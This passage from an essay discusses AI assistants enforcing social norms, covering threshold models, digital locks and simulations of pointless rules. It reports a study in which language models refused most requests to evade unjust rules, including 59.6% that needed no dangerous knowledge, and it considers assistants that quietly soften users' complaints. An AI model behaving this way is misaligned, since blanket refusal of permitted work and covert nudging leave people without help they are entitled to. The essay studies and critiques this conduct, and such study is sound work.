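The model doesn't explain where people's thresholds come from. It also assumes that everyone can see what all the others do and gives each person's actions equal weight, although people usually care more about what their friends do. Suppose someone will riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined in, and 48 people have. If 15 of their 20 friends in the crowd are among the 48, and friends count double, it will seem to them that 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5%, and they will join too. Friendships can also stop a change from spreading. When Granovetter's team added friendships to a crowd of 100 with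 evenly spaced thresholds, the most common result in most of their simulations was one rioter instead of 100.

If each of the ten employees were equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 9, the probability that nobody had a threshold of 0 would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so many bad norms would survive by chance even without an AI system upholding them.

In real life, people also do things by accident. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome depend less on exactly who is in the group. If someone at Ana's office falls asleep early and misses a message, colleagues may mistake this for the first act of dissent, and the change can begin without a dissenter. So deterring one person may matter less than it does in the table. However, an assistant that reminds everyone about every missed message would also prevent most of these accidents.

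The model also applies to good norms. If family members start to insult each other once enough of the others do, deterring the first insult could save the norm of civility. An assistant that discourages every first breach helps preserve whatever norms a group already has, so its designers need a way to tell which ones are worth preserving.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Someone who wants to break a rule may ask a chatbot how to do it, and a refusal could be enough to put them off. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether language models take into account how good the rule is. They used 1,290 invented requests from people who wanted to evade a rule, including 67 about rules made by families. Others concerned governments, employers, landlords and schools. Some of the rules were fair, and served as a comparison. In the rest of the cases, the rule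 had one of four defects:

- whoever imposed it had no right to;
- the rule itself was unjust or absurd;
- someone applied it unfairly, for example to things people had done before it existed;
- the rule was reasonable, but the user had a very good reason to break it.

An AI model wrote the requests, and automated checks removed those in which a reasonable person might have defended the rule. The researchers sent the remaining requests to 18 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other developers. Another model judged the replies.

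The models gave usable help with only 24.6% of the requests to evade bad rules and refused or avoided the rest. They helped with 4.2% of the requests to evade fair rules, so the quality of the rule made some difference. Safety explains part of the caution, because more than half of the requests about bad rules called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to break into computers. But the models also turned down 59.6% of the requests that needed no such knowledge.

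They often seemed to notice the problem with the rule. In 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, the reply considered whether the rule deserved to be followed, as did more than half of the refusals. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because human reviewers found the judging model too generous on this point.

Models that refused less were not necessarily better at telling fair rules from bad ones. Grok 4 helped people evade 58% of the bad rules, but also 33.5% of the fair ones. The versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests to evade bad rules. Claude and Gemini models were best at telling fair rules from bad ones, but no model did it well. Newer models may behave differently.

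Pattison and colleagues call this pattern "blind refusal", but some of the refusals may have been sensible. They counted a reply as a refusal if it offered only legal alternatives, such as an appeal. A good letter may work better than evasion for a tenant whose landlord has invented a rule after the fact, but it probably won't for the journalist in one of their examples, who faces censorship in a dictatorship.

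The test also gave the models an account in which the injustice was obvious. A real chatbot hears only one side and usually can't check it. Ana's teenage cousin could describe a reasonable curfew as tyranny, and a chatbot that believed every such story would help people evade fair rules too. A chatbot therefore has good reason to ask questions first, but not to treat all rules alike.

Pattison and colleagues also worry that chatbots could reduce what people know about getting round unfair rules. Workers and tenants have long shared such advice in public forums. If they start asking chatbots in private instead, the forums will stop growing, and the chatbots may refuse to pass on the advice already there. People would also no longer see how many others object to the same rule, which could prolong pluralistic ignorance.

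### The case against perfect enforcement

Ana can ignore a prompt, and someone refused by a chatbot can ask a friend. Digital locks, which stop people from using a product in ways its maker hasn't permitted, leave no such way out. Kerr (2010) argues in *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* that if such locks were everywhere, people would lose both the ability and the desire to develop practical wisdom, the good judgement that virtue requires.

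People deserve credit for holding back an insult only if they could have said it, and they become kinder by making such choices and learning from the bad ones. As the philosopher John Harris says, in a line Gavaghan (2017) quotes in *Lex Machina*, "There is no virtue in doing what you must." If an assistant blocks every insult, its users' politeness earns them no credit and doesn't improve their character.

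The claim about credit is too strong. Ana's mother has never wanted to insult anybody, and the fact that software would have stopped her doesn't make her less kind. But she loses a way to show her kindness, since nobody could tell it from the effect of the software. The claim about character is more plausible, because an assistant that blocks insults gives Ana less practice in restraint, just as automatic steering gave less practice to the drivers who never learned to take turns.

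The main reply is that victims of cruelty gain nothing from the offender's freedom. If Ana sends her brother a vicious message, her chance to choose well doesn't comfort him, and he never agreed to be hurt for the sake of her moral education. Gavaghan notes that if we let someone do harm and then punish them, at least two people suffer, whereas prevention could have spared both. People already rely on door locks and passwords instead of trusting everyone's conscience, and they still have plenty of opportunities to be good. Ana could still decide whether to forgive her brother or visit him when he is ill.

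This reply seems decisive for threats and sustained abuse. It is weaker for a single rude remark, where the harm is small and siblings may learn something from making up afterwards. It also depends on the assistant enforcing a good norm. If the assistant blocked Ana from complaining about doing all the care, she would be the victim, and being free to break the norm would protect her.

Perfect enforcement also prevents people from breaking a rule in an emergency. Gavaghan describes a New Zealand driver who drove over the alcohol limit to take a badly bleeding friend to hospital. The court accepted this as a defence, but a device that stopped the car from starting would have prevented the journey. Similarly, an assistant that blocked all harsh messages could stop Ana from sending "Get out of there now, you idiot" when her brother is in danger.

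Dissenters can't start a change by breaking a rule if the rule can't be broken. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov asks how American history would have gone if a device had physically kept Rosa Parks out of the seats reserved for white passengers. Gavaghan replies that people are good at getting round such obstacles. When the owners of a London building installed metal spikes to keep homeless people from sleeping there, the spikes caused public outrage and protesters sabotaged similar ones. But Gavaghan admits that a flowerbed in the same spot might have kept people away without anyone noticing. Similarly, people might not notice an assistant that quietly softens complaints, and so might not resist it.

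In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) applies these worries to AI that enforces the law. Günther fears that people who comply automatically will lose moral skill and stop criticising the rules, and cites the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's argument that perfect enforcement makes it harder to build support for changing unjust laws. But Günther thinks it would be hard to object to a car that won't start for a drunk driver, and treats the question as a matter of degree.

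The argument about change is stronger for social norms than for laws. A parliament can repeal a law that everybody obeys, whereas a social norm usually disappears because people stop following it. Even imperfect enforcement can prevent this, as in the office example, where a single reminder was enough.

Gavaghan suggests making some rules difficult to break instead of impossible. A speed limiter could have an override that alerts the police, so that a driver could speed to hospital and explain later. People could also still break a rule openly in protest, as Parks did. But an alert can deter dissent. If the override in Ana's office alerted the manager whenever someone ignored an evening message, the person with threshold 0 might decide to reply after all. For most social norms, it would be better to let people override the assistant without reporting them.

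### Can pointless rules be useful?

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, found a possible reason for a machine to enforce a rule that does nobody any good. They simulated groups of agents that earned points by eating berries. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. The poison took effect only 100 steps later and reduced what the agents gained from every berry they ate afterwards.

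The agents could punish each other with a beam. The agent that fired it lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups, agents that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the others, and any agent that punished them gained 15 points overall. In other groups, eating either the poisonous berry or one harmless kind had these effects, so these groups had a useful rule and a pointless one.

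Without any rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because they couldn't connect the poisoning with something they had eaten so long before. The useful rule helped, and agents that also had the pointless rule spent even less time poisoned. Late in training, they also broke the rules less often, although they had two to follow instead of one. Some groups with only the useful rule went back to punishing innocent agents, but groups with both rules did not. Köster and colleagues think the pointless rule gave agents more practice at punishing, a skill they could then use to enforce the useful rule.

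Despite this benefit, every justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. Groups with the pointless rule earned more in total only in the middle of their training. The researchers supplied the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded those who punished them. The agents had to learn everything from scratch, including how to move and aim, while adults already know how to show disapproval. Unlike the simulated agents, people can also resent a pointless rule and lose respect for whoever enforces it.

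The finding may carry over best to people who are still learning how norms work, such as children or newcomers to a group. A child who reminds a cousin that nobody starts eating before Grandma sits down practices speaking up, and may find it easier to object when the cousin bullies someone. But the simulated agents benefited from enforcing the rules themselves. If an assistant reminded the cousin instead, the child would miss that practice and the family would still have the pointless rule.
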